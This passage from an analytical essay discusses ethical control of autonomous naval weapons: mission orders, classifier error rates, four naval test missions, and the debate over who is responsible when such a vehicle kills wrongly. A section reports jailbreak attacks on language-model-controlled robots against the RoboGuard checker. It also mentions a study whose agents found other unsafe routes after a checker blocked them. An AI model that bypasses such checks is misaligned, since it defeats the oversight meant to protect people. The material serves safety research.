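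Constraints in an order are less useful when the vehicle cannot keep them. In the search-and-sample mission, a ship approaching at 20 knots will pass within 1,000 metres whatever the vehicle does. The search ends with a constraint outcome, but the vehicle is still in the ship's path. A ranking agent could treat breaking the 1,000-metre limit as less serious than a collision and have the vehicle dive beneath the ship. That is the better result, but the software has treated the distance as a preference when the commander wrote it as a limit. The commander would need to specify in the order which limits the vehicle may break, and what it may break them to avoid.

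A governor fits more easily into an order. The order could specify where and when the vehicle may attack, and the governor could examine each attack within those limits. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends giving executive decisions to software with explicit rules, so that people can verify them. All three designs do this, and all depend on sensor data.

### A perfect rule with an imperfect sensor

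Suppose a vehicle has a flawless rule that it may attack only hostile vessels. It patrols a strait with 1,000 contacts, of which 5 are hostile. Its classifier, the software that labels each contact, flags 95% of the hostile vessels as hostile, but also 2% of the others.

| | Number of contacts | Flagged as hostile | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 5 | 4.75 | 0.25 |
| Not hostile | 995 | 19.9 | 975.1 |
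| Total | 1,000 | 24.65 | 975.35 |

The numbers are averages, so they include fractions of ships. The proportion of flagged vessels that are really hostile is:

4.75 ÷ 24.65 ≈ 19%

Even though the software follows the rule perfectly, about four in five of the vessels that the rule allows the vehicle to attack are fishing boats, merchant ships or others that it must not attack. The rule also blocks an attack on any hostile vessel that the classifier misses, and the chance that it will miss at least one of the five hostile vessels is more than one in five.

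If engineers tested the classifier on a range with 500 hostile and 500 neutral vessels, it would flag 475 hostile ones and 10 neutral ones, so 98% of its flags would be correct. In the strait, only 19% of its flags are correct because hostile vessels are so rare there. An officer who took the 95% detection rate to mean that a flagged vessel is 95% certain to be hostile would greatly overestimate that probability, and a governor whose certainty threshold rested on the same mistake would let all 25 or so flags through.

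A second look helps if its errors are independent of the first look's errors. In that case, with the same error rates, about 92% of the vessels flagged twice would be hostile. But a trawler that sounds like a frigate will probably still sound like one ten minutes later, so a second look with the same sonar may add little. A different sensor, such as a camera, would help more. The vehicle could also refer flagged vessels to a person, who would receive about 20 false alarms for every 5 real targets and might come to trust the machine too much or too little.

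The commander can make the classifier's flags more reliable by limiting where the vehicle may attack. Suppose he allows attacks only in the approach to an enemy naval base, where 5 of the 20 contacts are hostile. The classifier will flag on average 4.75 hostile vessels and 0.3 others, so about 94% of its flags will be correct. The vehicle needs only its position to obey this limit. A simple boundary may therefore protect more civilians than a complex rule about who is hostile, if the commander is right about who uses those waters.

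### Language models that plan and checkers that screen their plans

The Naval Postgraduate School group objected to artificial intelligence at the top level of control because people cannot predict what it will do. Since then, researchers have started using large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to plan robot missions from instructions in everyday language. Many add a formal checker to block unsafe plans. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) is an early example.

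These checkers often use linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to true-or-false statements. A rule might be "always stay out of Area D". A plan is a finite list of actions, so a checker can go through it and always reach an answer. The group's argument from undecidability therefore doesn't rule out checking plans this way.

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, present a checker called RoboGuard. A designer first gives it general rules, such as not to harm anyone, and a description of what the robot can do. While the robot is working, RoboGuard operates in two stages:

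1. A language model reads the rules and the robot's current map of its surroundings, and reasons step by step about how each rule applies. If the map shows a person in a corridor, it might write a formal rule against entering that corridor. This model never sees the user's instructions, so a malicious user cannot talk it out of the rules.
2. A conventional program checks the plan from the robot's main language model against these formal rules. If the plan complies, the robot carries it out. If not, the program replaces it with behaviour that does.

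The researchers tested RoboGuard with seven kinds of harmful task, such as blocking an emergency exit or colliding with a person. They used "jailbreaks", prompts written to get around a language model's safeguards. They ran 210 simulated trials for each kind of attack.

| Attack in simulation | Success without RoboGuard | Success with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
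| Standard jailbreak template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Jailbreak written by the RoboPAIR program | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR with access to RoboGuard's internal state | Not applicable | 5.2% |

RoboGuard did not stop the robot from completing any of the safe tasks. On a real wheeled robot, all 35 of RoboPAIR's harmful requests succeeded without RoboGuard, and none succeeded with RoboGuard running. These are strong results against deliberate misuse, although the robot's planner and RoboGuard's first stage both used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and the robot was unarmed. A rule not to harm anyone would not work for a vehicle armed with a torpedo, because its rules have to separate lawful harm from unlawful harm.

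Ravichandran and colleagues also prove that the second stage always produces a plan that is safe under the formal rules from the first stage. The failures therefore came from the first stage, for example when the language model had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon. In one set of tests, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time when the model reasoned step by step to write its rules, and 12.8% of the time when it did not. RoboGuard needs an accurate map. In a demonstration where a user told the robot to find a person and run into them, RoboGuard wrote no rule to protect the person until the robot's sensors had detected them.

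Other systems have a similar weakness. In *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2026), a language model turns instructions for a small drone into a formal mission, and a program checks whether the drone can complete it from its starting position. Dividing the mission into parts cut the planning time for a 30-second flight from 286 seconds to 41. The check can show that a mission is possible, but not that it is the one the user asked for. *As You Wish* (2026) goes further, using one language model to write a farm robot's plan and another to independently write the rules for checking it. The paper compares the second model's role to human oversight. But two models can misread an instruction in the same way, and neither can be held responsible for the mission as an officer can.

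*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, identifies translation into formal rules as the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of language models' translations into a standard planning language had the right meaning. The review also found that checks during operation cover only single actions or short sequences. In a study of agents that carry out transactions with software tools, a checker blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe ways to proceed. As a result, in most settings they completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. This result comes from a single study, and none of its agents controlled a vehicle. The review rates the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims as very uncertain.

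Whether this research answers the Naval Postgraduate School group's objection depends on when the language model is used. The objection hardly applies if the model drafts an order before launch, because an officer can read the draft, rehearse every path and correct any mistranslation before signing it, and the vehicle then follows a fixed order. If the model chooses the vehicle's goals at sea, a checker can rule out certain actions, but the officer still cannot know beforehand what the vehicle will do within those limits. With RoboGuard's design, the officer could not know the exact limits beforehand either, because a language model writes them during the mission.

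A language model could also plan within a single goal, a use of artificial intelligence that the group already accepts. It might choose the route for searching Area A while a checker enforced depth and distance limits the officer had approved before launch. Given how the transaction agents behaved, the order should not let the model keep proposing new plans after the checker blocks one. The vehicle could instead treat the blocked plan as a constraint outcome and go on to the step the officer chose for that case.

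## Permission to use force in four naval test missions

If a vehicle needs a person's consent before it fires, its order has to specify whom it asks, how long it waits, and what it does if nobody answers. The Naval Postgraduate School group studied this from March 2019 to March 2020 with the arms manufacturer Raytheon, whose missile division paid for the study. Don Brutzman and Curtis Blais wrote the school's report with Hsin-Fu Wu, a Raytheon engineer. On their main question, they concluded that qualified robots can correctly follow human orders.

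The authors wanted to influence the design of autonomous undersea weapons, but all four of their missions use aircraft or surface craft, which can normally communicate by radio. They chose unclassified missions to stand in for classified ones. For each mission, the method was to write the order in AVCL, check it with the ontology, run it in simulation, and repeat these steps until the order was ready.

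The missions follow US Air Force strategist John Boyd's decision cycle of observe, orient, decide and act. The vehicle identifies contacts in the "orient" step. In the "decide" step, a person authorises force, either at the time or in advance. *Ethical Control Mission Diagrams* (Brutzman and McGhee, 2019) presents the missions as flow charts, which Brutzman turned into order files.

| Mission | What the vehicle does alone | Where a person must confirm | If no answer comes |
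|---|---|---|---|
| Sailor overboard | Goes to the sailor, searches, keeps watch | Nowhere after launch | It carries on |
| Lifeboat tracking | Finds the lifeboat, marks it, stays with it and reports | Only if it loses the boat and needs a new position | It returns for recovery |
| Pirate boats | Finds the merchant ship, photographs and classifies nearby boats | Before it warns the pirates | It goes back to tracking the merchant ship, if silence counts as refusal |
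| Hospital ship decoy, version with a permission step | Moves towards the signals and identifies the contact | Before it attacks | The order sets no time limit; a refusal sends it to search for intruders |

### Two rescue missions

In the first mission, a ship launches a drone or small boat to find a sailor who has fallen overboard. The vehicle stays close enough for the crew to take manual control or order it to keep back from the rescuers. If the radio fails, the crew can't give that order, and a drone hovering over the sailor could obstruct the rescue helicopter. It would be safer to launch the vehicle with a minimum distance from other aircraft already set.

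The lifeboat mission takes place over the horizon, where the link may fail for long periods. While the vehicle can see the lifeboat, it treats silence as an instruction to stay. If it has lost the boat and cannot reach anyone for guidance, it goes home, so a broken radio could end the search for people who are still adrift. The diagram also allows preset guidance, so a commander could instead tell the vehicle in advance to keep searching until its fuel runs low.

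While tracking the lifeboat, the vehicle stays close, sends reports, checks whether another craft has come to relieve it, and then repeats these steps. The group had earlier banned loops, but Brutzman and McGhee note on the diagram that this is "not unbounded looping", because people can choose the next task through orders or presets. The 2020 report does not repeat the ban, but it requires every loop to have a condition that ends it.

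Low fuel can serve as that condition. In the diagram, the vehicle then lands on the lifeboat, attaches itself to it or drifts nearby, running a beacon while power remains. So the mission will still end, as long as the vehicle detects that its fuel is low. But people can review only the transitions, not every path. If a lap had five goals, each with two outcomes that kept the vehicle in the loop, there would be 32 routes through one lap and more than 10³⁶ through 24 laps.

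The time limits on individual goals restart on every lap, so the loop needs its own limit. The report lists the precise expression of such conditions in AVCL as future work.

### Pirates and conditional permission

In the third mission, the vehicle overtakes pirates in small boats who are trying to seize a merchant ship. The order, in Brutzman's (2019) *PiratesSeizingMerchantDefense.xml*, has four main decisions between finding the ship and opening fire:

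| Decision | Who makes it | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the vehicle classified the boats correctly? | Operational commander | Ask about warnings | Track the merchant ship |
| Should it start warning the pirates? | Operational commander | Tell the merchant crew, then warn | Track the merchant ship |
| Are the pirates retreating? | Vehicle | Track the merchant ship | Check whether they are attacking |
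| Are they attacking? | Vehicle | Counterattack | Stay close and keep watching |

The vehicle warns the pirates by loudspeaker, lights, siren, smoke and radio. It needs permission even for this, because a warning may provoke them.

According to the report, a person must order lethal force before the vehicle uses it. In the order file, the last consent comes before the warnings, and the vehicle does not request it again when the pirates attack. So the commander has in effect approved an attack on these boats if the pirates attack first. This lets the vehicle defend the crew after its radio fails. If the pirates retreat, the vehicle needs new confirmation before it can attack.

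However, the permission does not expire. While the pirates neither retreat nor attack, the vehicle watches them in a loop. Two goals in the loop each have a duration of 6,000 seconds, so one lap could last more than three hours. In that time the pirates might take hostages into their boats, but the commander's approval would be based on photographs of boats without hostages.

The order also leaves the vehicle to decide what counts as an attack. The order represents this decision as a goal of monitoring transmissions and includes no test for whether, for example, a pirate aiming a rifle is attacking.

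The file contains several mistakes:

- It has a step at which people can interrupt the counterattack, but no branch leads there. Nor does any branch lead to the low-fuel step. This breaks the group's own condition that every goal be reachable.
- Before classifying the boats, the vehicle asks the commander to confirm its authority for the mission, but the file has no branch for failure. Under the default rule on the diagram, a failure without its own branch counts as a success, so the vehicle would go on to classify the boats even if the commander refused. It would still need his approval of the classifications before it could warn the pirates.
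- Vehicle number 102 is the lifeboat in some goals, the merchant ship in others and the recovery ship in others. A vehicle that relied on the number would not know which one to stay near.

The default rule is the most worrying of these because it would affect every order with a missing branch. A safer default would be to stop when the failure branch is missing.

### A hospital ship that appears to be a warship

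In the fourth mission, an adversary tries to trick a force into attacking a friendly hospital ship. Its agents covertly enter the harbour, board the ship and fix transmitters to the upper decks. They withdraw to a safe distance and switch on the transmitters, which emit signals like those of a hostile warship. A swarm of armed drones guarding the harbour detects the signals.

Brutzman and McGhee compare two orders for the swarm:

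| Stage | Order for immediate reaction | Order with identification and permission |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | People set the signal strength that counts as a threat and activate the swarm | The same |
| Detection | The swarm receives signals above that strength and moves towards them | The same |
| Identification | None | The swarm checks whether the contact is a friend, foe, neutral or unknown |
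| Permission | None at this point | The swarm asks the operational commander to confirm the counterattack |
| Action | The swarm attacks | The swarm attacks if the commander agrees; otherwise it falls back and searches for intruders |

Under the first order, the swarm damages or sinks the hospital ship. The paper calls this a war crime, but the outcome alone cannot settle that legal question. Under the second order, the commander refuses permission, the swarm spares the ship, and the defenders look for the people who planted the transmitters.

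The first order also includes a form of human permission. Whoever set the threshold and activated the weapons in effect consented in advance to attacks on anything that emits a strong enough signal. The adversary can meet that condition with a transmitter. A condition that is harder to fake, such as gunfire from the contact, would be better. The group's simplest kind of constraint might also have worked. The defenders know where their hospital ship is moored, so they could have forbidden attacks within 500 metres of it. The swarm could obey that limit without identifying anything or contacting anyone, though an enemy boat could shelter inside the zone.

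In the file for the second order, Brutzman's (2020) *HospitalShipEmDecoy3.Defender.EthicalControlOODA.xml*, the swarm is supposed to ask the commander for permission to attack whether identification succeeds or fails, so identification does not block the attack. The ship's safety then depends on what he sees. He would probably refuse if he saw a photograph of a white ship with red crosses. If he receives only a report of hostile signals from the harbour, the adversary may deceive him just as it deceives the machine.

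The file also contains a serious error. After the swarm moves towards the signals, the next step should be identification, as in the diagram, but in the file, completing that move leads directly to the attack. No branch leads to identification, the request for permission, the refusal or the search for intruders. A drone that followed this file exactly would attack without asking permission, as it would under the order for immediate reaction.

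The goal for moving towards the threat has no failure branch either. If the default rule from the other diagrams applies here, a drone that failed to reach the ship would also go on to the attack goal. The attack goal includes the description "Terrorist boat stopped, sunk" but does not specify a target in a form that software could check.

A wrong branch can have this effect because permission is only a step in the sequence. If the attack goal also had a constraint requiring valid permission from the commander, the faulty branch would still lead to that goal, but the constraint would stop the drone from firing. Davis and colleagues treat other limits this way, such as the distance from shipping lanes, and it would be a better way to handle permission. A reviewer could then check the attack goal alone instead of every route to it.

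The group's own methods could have caught the mistake. A person rehearsing the order would have noticed that the program never displayed the request for permission. Brutzman last modified this version of the file in February 2020, before the project ended. A later entry in the Naval Postgraduate School code repository reads "corrected mission sequence" but does not name the mission.

### Delegating without a link

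The report allows a person to give permission in advance, and suggests preset authorities, "time-outs for delegation" and permission periods as ways to write rules of engagement into an order. It does not work these out in detail. For the pirate mission, they might look like this:

| Method | What the commander could write | What the vehicle does without a link |
|---|---|---|
| Advance permission | "Fire on any of these three boats that fires on the merchant ship" | It may fire if the condition holds |
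| Time limit that ends in refusal | "Ask me, and hold fire if I do not answer within two minutes" | It asks, waits and holds fire |
| Time limit that ends in delegation | "Ask me, and if I do not answer within two minutes, fire if the boats are firing" | It asks, waits, and may then fire |
| Expiry | "This permission ends at noon" | It may use the permission until noon and must hold fire afterwards |

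An order must specify whether a time-out counts as a failure or as a constraint outcome, because the two have opposite effects. The request for permission in the decoy order has no time limit, so a drone whose message never arrived might wait indefinitely. If a time-out counted as a failure, as in most of the group's work, the drone would fall back and search for intruders. If it counted as a constraint outcome, the drone would return for recovery. Either result protects the hospital ship, but the second takes the drone out of the harbour while the intruders are still there.

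Expiry limits the damage from outdated orders. A vehicle might break a ceasefire for up to six hours after the ceasefire begins if its permission lasts six hours, or for up to four days if its permission covers a four-day mission. The commander gives up some protection in return. If pirates attack an hour after the permission expires and the link is down, the vehicle is not allowed to fire.

### When waiting costs lives

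Suppose the pirates start shooting at the merchant crew before the commander has confirmed the classifications, and the radio is dead. Under the order file, the vehicle cannot fire. It can follow the ship and record what happens, but people it could have saved may die.

Whether delegation would save lives overall depends on the likelihood and cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the contact is hostile, *W* the number of innocent people who will die if the vehicle waits and the contact is hostile, and *F* the number who will die if it fires and the contact is not. Firing costs fewer innocent lives on average when:

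p × W > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F ÷ (F + W)

If waiting would lead to the deaths of 20 sailors and the suspected pirate boat might instead carry 5 fishermen, the threshold is 5 ÷ 25, or 20%. If the contact might be a hospital ship with 500 people aboard, and waiting would again lead to 20 deaths, the threshold is 500 ÷ 520, or about 96%. These thresholds are not legal tests, and a commander may not fire on a boat that is probably full of fishermen just because the chance that it is a pirate boat exceeds 20%. But the difference between them does show why a commander might reasonably delegate more in the pirate mission than in the harbour.

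The calculation also assumes that the adversary cannot manipulate *p*, but the decoy is meant to do that. The adversary can exploit the rule for what the vehicle does when it receives no reply, too. If silence means "hold fire", the adversary can stop the vehicle from firing by jamming the link, and if it means "fire", an adversary who jams the link and plants the transmitters can make the vehicle sink the hospital ship. Leaving the decision to the vehicle when no reply comes is therefore defensible only when the remaining evidence is hard to fake, as when the pirates are already shooting.

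The report's historical example is also a case in which hesitation was dangerous. On 12 October 2000, al-Qaeda bombers attacked the destroyer USS *Cole* in Yemen with a small boat full of explosives. The report cites the attack as a precedent for deception and states that the rules of engagement hindered the crew's response. But the deception was the reverse of the decoy, because a hostile boat looked harmless. Requiring the crew to identify the boat and ask permission would have done little to help, and might have slowed them further.

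A boat at 30 knots covers 500 metres in about 32 seconds. In that time, the vehicle would have to identify the boat and request permission, and the commander would have to understand the request and answer. Brutzman and McGhee call this step a "rapid-response human checkpoint" but do not set a time for it. They also claim in their diagram that ethical constraints accelerate defence, but they give no response times. The version with permission has two more steps before an attack, and is faster only in that the defenders start looking for the real intruders sooner.

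A commander can make waiting less dangerous by letting the vehicle do everything short of firing while it asks for permission. In the harbour, it could move between the suspicious boat and the ship, sound a siren and alert the crew. These actions may not stop a suicide bomber, so a commander who insists on live permission for every shot has to accept that permission will sometimes come too late.

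### Four qualification levels

Navies let sailors do dangerous jobs only after they qualify. The authors propose that vehicles should qualify too, and derive four levels from the missions:

| Level | What the vehicle qualifies to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic | Use lifesaving force in close coordination with the commander | Sailor overboard |
| 2. Intermediate | Use lifesaving force far from the commander | Search and rescue |
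| 3. Advanced | Use lifesaving or lethal force over long periods, with restraint throughout | Counter-piracy |
| 4. Operational standard | Use lifesaving or lethal force where an adversary contests or deceives | Protecting a force from attack |

In the paper, "lifesaving force" means rescue work. Even at Level 4, a person must confirm who the contact is and authorise lethal force. But Level 4 covers places where an enemy may be jamming the link, so a commander there might have to rely on advance permission, the kind the decoy exploits.

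The authors suggest qualifying a vehicle with a checklist like those for sailors, tests in a virtual environment, and scenarios designed to provoke it into breaking its constraints. Each version of the hardware and software would have its own record. This is sensible, since an update could change how a vehicle responds to a scenario it had already passed. Experienced officers as well as engineers would review the results.

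The scale combines distance, duration, lethality and deception, which do not always increase together. An unarmed vehicle that searches for mines under heavy jamming faces the conditions of Level 4 without using any force. An armed drone that never leaves its harbour may face deception even though it is close to its commander. Rating each factor separately would describe both vehicles more accurately. The levels also lack pass marks. A navy would have to decide how many hospital ships a vehicle may misidentify in 1,000 trials before it fails, and how varied those trials must be.

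### What the study tested

Brutzman and McGhee designed the adversary, both versions of the defence and the result of each. They depicted the sinking of the hospital ship as an outcome of the order for immediate reaction, but did not test this in repeated trials. The fictional adversary follows a fixed list of seven steps and never jams the request for permission, forges an answer or changes its plan when the swarm fails to attack. A team of outsiders free to try these tactics would provide much better evidence. Two people from Raytheon and two from the Naval Postgraduate School reviewed the report.

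The group also did less testing than the conclusions suggest. By the time of the report, it had run the sailor-overboard mission with a person supplying the answers, and had laid out all four missions in its simulator. Future work still included updating the simulator for the current version of AVCL, displaying the missions in it, and automatically testing every choice in every mission. In a set of slides from that September, *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems using Formal Mission Ontologies for Undersea Warfare*, Brutzman (2020) marked the sailor-overboard simulation "update in progress". The report states that completing the missions demonstrates the method's logical soundness, but the slides list this as something the group expected to demonstrate.

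Later documents describe more simulation, including the Naval Postgraduate School's project page *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, which demonstrates several scenarios through simulation playback. The study and its follow-ups therefore support the claim that officers can express such missions in a common format and that software can run them. They do not measure how often a vehicle would identify a contact correctly, how quickly a commander would answer, or how either would cope with a determined opponent.

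Field trials could supply some of those measurements. According to a Naval Postgraduate School project summary, the group was still preparing for field experiments in 2021. An undated summary from the school places the test missions just short of technology readiness level 5, roughly the middle of a nine-point scale, where engineers test a technology in realistic conditions. The 2020 report also recommended that the US Navy include ethical control in its Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture, a set of common software standards for uncrewed craft. The undated summary lists evaluating that architecture as a milestone, but does not report that the Navy has adopted the group's method.

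## Whether a commander can be responsible for what the vehicle does

The Naval Postgraduate School group wants a commander to approve each order and answer for what the vehicle does under it. Holding him responsible seems fair if he has been careless, for example by signing the hospital ship order without noticing that it skips the request for permission. It is harder to defend if he has taken every precaution the group recommends and the vehicle still kills the wrong people.

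Suppose a commander sends an uncrewed underwater vehicle to torpedo enemy minelayers in the approaches to their base. Lawyers have found the order lawful, and he has rehearsed every path through it. He has also read the test report on the classifier, which labelled only one harmless vessel in 1,000 as hostile. On the second day, while it is out of contact, the vehicle labels a trawler as a minelayer and sinks it, killing the crew of six. The vehicle has followed its order exactly, and nothing on board has broken.

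### The argument that nobody is responsible

People usually divide responsibility for a machine between its maker and its operator. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, illustrates this with a candle. Someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode. According to Matthias, a person is responsible only if he knows the facts surrounding his action and can choose among alternatives. An operating manual gives the operator this knowledge and control by describing what the machine will do.

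A machine that learns while it works may do things that no manual describes. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that records what each stretch of ground looks like and how hard it was to cross, then uses these records to choose its route. If the vehicle drives into a hole, the operator did not steer it there. The programmer can say that the software was sound and that the vehicle chose its route from what it had learned on Mars. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be responsible.

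Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, extends this argument to war. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. Together, Matthias and Sparrow provide this argument:

1. A person is responsible for a death only if he had control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. When an autonomous weapon chooses its own target, its programmers and its commander lack this control and foresight.
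3. The machine cannot be responsible, because nobody can meaningfully blame or punish it.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible when such a weapon wrongly kills someone.
5. People fight a war justly only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it.
6. Therefore, it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow defends the fifth step by saying that an army which kills people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin", and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Matthias does not draw Sparrow's conclusion, because he thinks it unrealistic to expect society to give up learning machines. Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, disputes Sparrow's argument. He distinguishes it from worries about the spread or misuse of autonomous weapons, because the argument, if sound, would show that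 the weapons are wrong in principle.

The third step depends on Sparrow's view that punishment has to make the offender suffer. He also thinks that a machine able to suffer in the relevant sense would be a moral person, whose death in battle would matter as much as a soldier's. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges the assumption that nobody can punish a machine. But even if a navy could punish the vehicle that sank the trawler, the families would still want to know why someone sent it there.

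Sparrow's argument applies less clearly to the trawler than to the surrendering soldiers. He accepts that an officer who fires long-range artillery is responsible if a shell lands off target, because the officer took that risk. He would say the same of an autonomous weapon that was merely unpredictable. In his view, the officer's responsibility weakens when the machine acts on reasons of its own, much as a child soldier does. A commander does not fully control a child soldier, even one more likely than a bomb to kill the right person. The vehicle sank the trawler because it mislabelled a sound, not because it had reasons of its own for killing fishermen, so the case is closer to a shell landing off target.

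Matthias's argument fits the case better. If the classifier is a neural network, it contains no rules that the commander could read, so the commander has to rely on test results. Those results are still informative if the navy stops the classifier from learning before launch, because the vehicle then carries the same classifier that the testers examined. If the classifier keeps learning at sea, the results describe an earlier version of it.

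Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, says that a responsibility gap exists only if a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. Suppose a careful sonar operator had heard the trawler and made the same mistake. He would have to explain himself, but many people would not blame him. If they are right, using a machine in this case has not removed anyone's guilt, but it has removed a person who could explain the identification.

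### The Naval Postgraduate School group's reply

The group bases its reply on how navies treat crewed ships. A commander is responsible for the proper use of every ship and aircraft assigned to him, including those he cannot contact. He can accept this because he has reason to trust his subordinates: they have qualified for the task, they have understood and acknowledged the order, and they can recognise how the task is going and whether they are still within its limits. The group argues that a commander can trust a vehicle in the same way. Robots do exactly what programmers and operators tell them, even when those people meant something else. A commander who understands the order and trusts the vehicle's tested behaviours can therefore foresee enough to be responsible for the result.

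The claim that robots do as people tell them is true of the sequence of goals, since a person specified that Goal 3 follows a failure at Goal 1. But nobody told the vehicle that this trawler was a minelayer. That label came from a classifier that engineers had trained on examples. One can still say that the software ran as programmed, but that would be true whatever label it produced, so it doesn't help the commander foresee the mistake.

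The comparison with crewed ships has another weakness, because an uncrewed vehicle has no captain to answer for the decision to fire. Naval tradition supports holding the vehicle's commander responsible in the way an admiral is. It does not show that he also takes on the captain's share of the responsibility, since no admiral has ever had to answer alone for a captain's decision.

In their 2017 position paper, Brutzman and colleagues claim only that one person can be responsible for a correct and ethical mission *definition*. The commander in the trawler case met that responsibility because his order was correct and lawful, but this does not settle who is responsible for the six deaths.

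In the same year, the group took two positions on foresight. It said that liability, whether legal or moral, assumes that people can reasonably foresee the outcomes for which they are liable. It also said that anyone who deploys a system capable of lethal action is liable for what it then does, "even if unforeseen". These statements are compatible if "unforeseen" means that the commander did not foresee something he should have foreseen. They conflict if it means that he is liable for everything. The two readings have different consequences for the trawler case:

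| Kind of responsibility | If he answers only for what he could reasonably foresee | If he answers for everything |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Yes, because the vehicle would not have been there without his order | Yes |
| Role | Yes, because the vehicle was under his command | Yes |
| Accountability | Yes, he must explain why he accepted the risk | Yes, even for a risk that nobody could have known about |
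| Moral blame | Only if he took too great a risk or should have found out more | The same, because a rule cannot make a careful person blameworthy |
| Liability | Only for harm he could have foreseen | Yes, however careful he was |

Criminal guilt depends on conditions that the law sets separately.

What the commander could foresee depends on how one describes the event. He could not have known that the vehicle would sink this particular trawler on the second day. But suppose he expected 15 harmless vessels to pass the vehicle during the mission. If the classifier's errors are independent, the chance that it will label at least one of them as hostile is:

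1 − 0.999¹⁵ ≈ 1.5%

He could have calculated this before launch, so the risk of killing a civilian crew was foreseeable. Whether he deserves blame depends on whether it was reasonable to accept that risk to stop the minelayers. For whoever authorises 100 such missions, the probability of at least one such error is about 78%.

A commander can be accountable for a risk he was right to take. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* draws on the philosopher Michael Walzer's view that people who use violence to prevent a greater evil still carry a moral burden. The essay argues that this burden must stay with the people who decide to use force. It adds that a commander may also incur it by refusing to use a machine that could reasonably have reduced civilian harm. A commander who chose a crewed submarine over the autonomous vehicle would still carry a moral burden if the submarine's sonar operators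 made more mistakes.

### Control over a risk

Himmelreich shows what is at stake between the gap argument and its critics by setting out three claims that cannot all be true. For the trawler, they would be:

- The commander did not control whether this crew died.
- Responsibility requires control.
- The commander is responsible for this crew's death.

Himmelreich gives up the last claim. He argues that the commander is responsible for something else, which he did control. On Himmelreich's definition, a commander controls an outcome if he can give an order that meets two conditions:

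- If he gives the order, the outcome occurs in all relevantly similar situations.
- If he does not give it, the outcome does not occur in any of them.

A commander who orders a reliable weapon to bomb a certain compound at a certain time controls whether it bombs the compound. The commander in the trawler case did not have this control over the crew's deaths. If he had given the same order on a day when the trawler's engine was running more quietly, the vehicle might not have attacked it. He did control a broader outcome, which was that the vehicle would go out and then attack some vessel or none. Without his order, there would have been no risk of an attack.

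In Himmelreich's view, this is enough to make a commander answerable, meaning that he has to give his reasons and perhaps apologise. Himmelreich compares the commander with the head of a mountain rescue team who sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing that the attempt is dangerous. The climber and a ranger die. The head of the team has to explain why the attempt was worth the risk, but is to blame only if the decision was reckless or negligent.

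Some defenders of the gap argument reply that the commander lacks foresight even if he has control. Himmelreich answers that everyone knows weapons and people make mistakes, and that armed forces test new weapons and tell commanders how often those weapons fail. He also thinks we should expect more foresight from people when the stakes are high and when their job is to decide on behalf of others.

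A sceptic could fairly object that "some vessel or none" covers everything the vehicle could attack, so controlling this outcome amounts to controlling the launch, which nobody disputed. But the account still lets an inquiry ask why the commander chose those waters, whether he could have waited until the fishing season ended, and why one error in 1,000 was acceptable.

The account is less satisfying for the families. Suppose another commander gives the same order on the same evidence, and no trawler comes near his vehicle. Both commanders controlled the same risk, so on Himmelreich's view they are answerable for the same thing, although six people died in only one of the cases. People who believe in moral luck think that outcomes can change what someone is responsible for. They would hold the first commander responsible for the deaths and give up the claim that responsibility requires control.

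Himmelreich also limits his argument to commanders who have a real choice about whether to deploy the weapon. If an admiral chose the waters and ordered the commander to launch the vehicle, most of the questions about responsibility should go to the admiral.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, also drop the requirement of control. They propose that a high-ranking person, such as a general or president, accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do. Accepting it would be a condition of holding the office, and the office's prestige would be part of the compensation. They compare this person to a ship's captain, who accepts blame for his officers' actions even when nobody can trace those actions to him.

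Sparrow had rejected simply assigning responsibility to the commander, because this could punish him for something he did not control. Champagne and Tonkens answer that someone who knows the risks and freely accepts responsibility is not a scapegoat. They also expect the arrangement to discourage reckless use, since someone who will face punishment has a strong reason to check the weapon first. They do not endorse such weapons, and they argue that nobody should deploy one unless someone is willing to accept responsibility for it.

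In the trawler case, the arrangement would give the families a named person who had promised to answer for the deaths, and whom they could ask for an explanation or compensation. It is less clear that they could blame him. A man who agrees to pay his neighbour's fines has to pay them, but he has not committed the neighbour's offences. Champagne and Tonkens recognise this objection and reply that blame need not depend on having caused the harm. Their own comparison does not support this, because people who accept that a captain should lose his post over something his officers did may still think he did nothing wrong.

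Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard set stricter conditions. Chomanski (2023) explains in *A Moral Bind* that they would allow the use of an autonomous weapon only if someone had accepted responsibility for its actions beforehand. They call this a moral gambit, because the person hopes nothing unforeseen will happen but agrees to take the blame if it does. The person must accept responsibility voluntarily, as an individual, and with a good understanding of the weapon. Taddeo and Blanchard criticise Champagne and Tonkens for attaching responsibility to an office, which they think makes it nominal and risks creating scapegoats.

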